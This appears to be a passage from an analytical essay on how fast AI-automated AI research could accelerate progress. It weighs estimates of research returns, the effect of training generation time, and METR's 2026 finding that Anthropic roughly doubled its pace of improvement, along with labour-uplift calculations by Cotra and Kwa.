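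The condition becomes easier to meet again if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In the best case, the number of useful experiments doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and λ/β only needs to exceed 1. The dispute about whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs therefore affects both whether an explosion is possible and how much a thousand von Neumanns would add at the start.

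When σ is below 1 and experiments do not get cheaper, acceleration must eventually end, because labour matters less as it becomes more abundant. At a σ of 0.83 with equal weights, labour's effective weight falls from a half to a third when labour has risen 26-fold, and to a fifth at 1,000-fold. On those assumptions, a company with a λ/β of 2.5 would accelerate only until its labour had risen seven- or eightfold. Acceleration would also fade if coordination tools did not keep up with the growing workforce, as in the slower of Trammell's cases.

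### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Estimates for image recognition, the closest of these fields to modern AI, ranged from 0.8 to 2.4.

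They then adjusted the figures by judgement. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning, multiply the benefit of better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't register as savings in compute might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But the estimates come from years when researchers had more and more chips, which may have caused some of the progress. For a fixed stock of chips, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

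Davidson and Houlden (2025) chose a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, are somewhat higher.

| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, growing stock of chips | – | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed stock of chips | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
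| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |

The central figures imply an explosion, but only narrowly, and most of the ranges include values that imply none. The adjustment for fixed chips matters most to the thought experiment but has the least data behind it.

Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

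r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. Human ability varies widely, which suggests that people are not close to a general ceiling. Developers will also probably train the first AI systems that do research with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be a lot of waste to remove.

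Davidson and Houlden estimated how far an explosion would go before it reached this limit. They thought it about 60% likely that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years. To estimate the limit, they asked people how far software might surpass the brain's efficiency. In a comment on the paper, one of them accepted that their range for the limit was much too narrow, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

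### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort
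- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises

They take the first quantity to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a new model's score. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, those 4.5 points have to double effective research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

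The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become about 11 times as productive.

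Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI was little help, and they expect the latest points to be worth more than the early ones. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate, their threshold would drop to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

More recent evidence doesn't settle whether gains compound. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as they previously did in two. A one-off gain could also double the pace.

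The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

His estimate isn't independent evidence, because he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. By their own figures, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Much of the difference could come from the model's inputs. If Claude had really made Anthropic's staff 1.5 times as productive instead of four times, each point would be worth about 2.5%, and the loop would need to be six times as strong. Both estimates describe a loop in which people still do some of the work, so neither rules out an explosion once AI can do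 all of it.

### Generation time

The table's figure of six months to infinite efficiency relies on an unrealistic assumption. The research equation treats progress as continuous, so every tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the research. In practice, developers have to finish a new system before it can help them. Toby Ord explores the consequences in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), using "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once round the loop.

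Suppose each new generation takes three months, and the AI researchers work at a steady pace until it is ready. With λ at 1.2 and the same starting rate as before, efficiency would rise as follows:

| Months | A with continuous feedback | A with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 6 | infinite | 15 |
| 9 | – | 78 |
| 12 | – | 543 |

With three-month generations, efficiency rises by a larger factor each time, so growth is faster than exponential, but A is finite on every date. Ord proves that A always stays finite if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote hardly ever occurs in the usual models, but Ord concludes that we should expect it by default.

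Growth could become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrank so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the research that makes chips faster. If chip speeds doubled in two years, the AIs would think twice as fast and could double speeds again in one year, then again in six months. They would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the original and so on, their total would grow without limit and there would be no such date.

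Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing better training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. A training run alone can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. AI systems can rewrite the software tools around them in seconds, but Ord expects the improvements from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

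Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training as they went. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish a run in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times larger. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way. He expects growth to speed up while they fall, settle into a very fast exponential once they reach their minimum, and level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

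How soon superintelligence would arrive depends more on the length of a generation than on the lack of an asymptote. If getting from von Neumann-level AI researchers to superintelligence took eight generations, it would take two years with three-month generations and about four months with two-week generations. Ord points out that progress need not accelerate to be dangerous. A steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

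### Efficiency and capability

Ord notes that many models of an intelligence explosion describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. In these models, AI researchers become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but not more intelligent. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that under such models enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford.

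Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do half the tasks, the human staff move to the other half. At his preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output only about sixfold. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold, so it rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it. The number of AI researchers does not grow, and progress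 slows as it would for any team of fixed size.

Each side has its own r, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from the length of tasks AI can complete and how long research tasks usually take people. He finds that each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that had been left to humans.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
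|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too rough. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His estimate for efficiency is so close to the threshold that a 7% reduction would rule out an explosion.

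Estimates of how fast efficiency has been improving vary widely. Tadepalli combines four, ranging from about 3.2-fold a year to 9% a year. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and counts only methods that work equally well at every scale. If that were the right measure for a company with a fixed stock of chips, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, and an explosion would be impossible. Davidson argues that companies could still gain a lot at a fixed scale, which suggests that 9% is much too low. But even the correction in his invented example, which lowered the growth rate by a quarter, would reduce a return of 1.07 to about 0.8.

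The model also omits the computing power that experiments use, and a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely. The model treats superhuman skill at a task as just more efficiency at that task, so it doesn't fully capture AI with better research taste than any human. Such taste might make an explosion more likely.

### What human geniuses could start

In Tadepalli's model, human von Neumanns would raise output on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Doubling effective human labour would double the ceiling on research at any level of AI capability, but it would not change either of the returns that decide whether progress accelerates, so the clones would still bring only a one-off gain. That gain would be valuable if the last tasks left to people were the hardest.

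Human clones could try to improve themselves, for example by working out how to educate the next generation better. But each generation would take about twenty years, and in that time AI systems with three-month generations could go through 80 rounds of self-improvement. Emulations of von Neumann are an intermediate case. If they found ways to simulate a brain with less computing power, the same chips could run more of them. But a better way to train language models would not improve the emulations, because they run on different software.

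Human geniuses could build AI researchers that improve themselves. Suppose a company would need six years at today's pace to build AI that can do all of the company's research, and a thousand von Neumanns would triple that pace. They would finish in two years. A one-off gain in speed is enough because the task is finite.

After that, the thousand von Neumanns would have little effect on the pace, because there would be perhaps millions of AI researchers of similar ability. If r was above 1, they would have brought an explosion forward by four years. If r was 0.7, they would have brought forward a burst of progress that soon began to slow, though it might still make software 30 times as efficient in its first year.

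## How much AI researchers have sped up AI companies

AI companies are already running a rough version of the thought experiment. By 2026 they had added a huge amount of digital labour, while their stock of chips kept growing at its own pace. The AIs' abilities are much more uneven than von Neumann's, but their effect gives some idea of how much faster a company moves when labour is no longer scarce.

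### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

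METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

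The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. On Epoch AI's index, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, the company's models used to gain as much each year as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, and they now gain as much as they would from a 90-fold increase.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

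Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

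Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

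Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR relied largely on Anthropic's data, so its estimate does not independently confirm Anthropic's.

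### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

To progress twice as fast, a company must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that because training compute grew no faster than before, faster algorithmic progress must explain the whole acceleration. Suppose algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes. If algorithmic progress is now m times as fast, overall progress is twice as fast when ⅔m + ⅓ = 2, so m = 2.5. If algorithms provided only half of progress, m = 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

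Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally and that σ is 1, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and chips made up for the loss of easy ideas at the old pace but doesn't at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to stop progress from slowing down. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be about 10, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

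A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Cotra compares this to researchers thinking, reading, talking and typing at ten times their normal speed. Because of the parallelisation penalty, a company would need about 22 times as many equally able people to match a tenfold gain in speed if λ is 0.75, and about 316 times as many if λ is 0.4. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold, however many people it hired.

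The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table is again based on the assumption that algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, and it leaves out the correction for used-up ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift if labour has a weight of ½ | Labour uplift if labour has a weight of ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
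| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The correction for used-up ideas is even less certain. Suppose, as earlier, that β and λ are both about 1 and that algorithmic efficiency used to roughly triple every year. To keep algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace, the uplift would have to rise from 6 to 14 after three months, 32 after six months and about 170 after a year. If better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need, the uplift would have to reach only 9, 14 and 32 at those times.

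The acceleration that METR measured had lasted a year, and nobody reports an uplift anywhere near 170. Perhaps AI drove the acceleration for only part of that year, or the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than these values imply. Something besides labour may also have caused much of the acceleration.

Cotra's choice of σ matters less, unless it is far too high. At a σ of 0.83, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 7.7 times the labour instead of 6.3. But at a σ of 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labour could make progress only twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubled pace rules out the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists. He still thinks that a shortage of chips could slow progress later, when labour has risen much further. His conclusion holds only if AI labour caused most of the acceleration.

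### Code output and what staff report

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried in July to estimate the uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produced. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

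Kwa supposes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, an eightfold increase in code multiplies their total output by 8^½, or about 2.8.

Other elasticities give nearly the same uplift. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers who can code faster spend less time coding and more on other work. AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast for the total amount of code to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 3, researchers code almost all day, so AI only needs to have made coding 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

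AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for this lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that would lower the uplift to about 2. Researchers also now produce things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

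That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, partly because Kwa counts only help with coding, and only up to June. He also calculates that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the speed of research. Cotra needs a larger uplift because she is explaining a doubling of overall AI progress, and part of that progress comes from training compute that AI labour did not speed up. She also accounts for ideas being used up.

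Anthropic's staff informally put the uplift from internal models at about 12, according to Cotra, which is close to her own figure of 10.

People's reports of how much AI speeds them up have been badly wrong before. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. The researchers also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

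Surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report. Respondents may also report the wrong speedup. Redwood Research and Cotra both mean the speedup across all of a researcher's work, but someone who finishes one kind of task twelve times as fast could easily report an uplift of 12.

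### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a measure of progress that does not depend on benchmarks. It tested how well 13 of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not later training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

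This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Progress would then look very fast, but slow down when the backlog ran out.

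Prediction error also doesn't fully measure what a finished system can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that prediction error leaves out this training because it happens after pretraining.

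The opposite mismatch has now appeared at OpenAI, where prediction error departed from its trend but capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers explain the mismatch with a hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

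Anthropic may simply have gone through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that it was mainly OpenAI that sped up. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar doubling in their rate of progress in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first acceleration, but large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both.

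This would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration since then. If AI caused only half of that acceleration, Cotra's method would give a labour uplift of about 3 before the correction for used-up ideas.

A single large jump could also account for part of the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-off rise when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The redrawn line fits the data quite well, and it shows progress after the jump as about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump alone, though he grants that the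 scores of public models could be read that way by themselves.

Computing power may have contributed even though training compute grew no faster than before. Cotra's calculation assumes that the supply of chips for experiments also stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as many chips as that trend implied, the labour uplift needed to double the pace would fall from 6.3 to 4.2. Hiring may also have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it as a leading cause, and one of them thought it was the biggest.

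Better scores might also overstate the gain in ability. The index relies on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum on many of its benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) doubts how far the result carries over to complex real-world work. The AI-written papers that human judges rejected raise the same doubt. A company could raise these scores twice as fast without progressing twice as fast toward a system that opens new fields.

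### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

One year of data can't show whether the acceleration is compounding. METR's graph fits one straight line up to October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards, but a one-off gain in speed would produce the same pattern. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That would be a sign of compounding, but the scores are too noisy to tell.

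Davidson considers each link of the feedback loop separately. The METR report made him much more confident that better AI greatly increases research labour, because a moderate rise in capability had done so. He changed his mind only a little about how far extra labour can speed up research, since experiments could still become a bottleneck. He also notes that some recent progress came from AI research becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra effort. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks it only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow.

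Taken at face value, the staff reports do not suggest that the loop sustains itself yet. Reported uplift rose from 4 in March to about 12 in early November. At 29 index points a year, that is roughly 6% more productivity per point, well below the 15% that the loop needs by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. The March and November figures come from different kinds of report, so this comparison is very rough.

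### How the trial differs from a thousand von Neumanns

Anthropic's AI workers are far better at carrying out research than at directing it. In April, in a passage quoted by Kwa, the company described the speedup from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". By October, according to Bot Mutiny, METR still found that AI by itself could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

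If METR is right about the cause, AI that mostly wrote code and ran experiments about doubled the rate of progress while people kept making the main decisions. AI researchers at von Neumann's level would also supply judgement, so they should achieve more, provided the company had enough chips to test their ideas. However, Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout this period, whereas the thought experiment holds the supply of chips fixed.

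In the earlier example of a laboratory with 4,000 people, a thousand clones would provide a tenfold labour uplift only if each did the work of 36 ordinary researchers. The true number would be higher, because adding people helps less than making the existing researchers faster. Clones would have to make up the difference by choosing better experiments, which is the part of the work where AI has so far helped Anthropic least.
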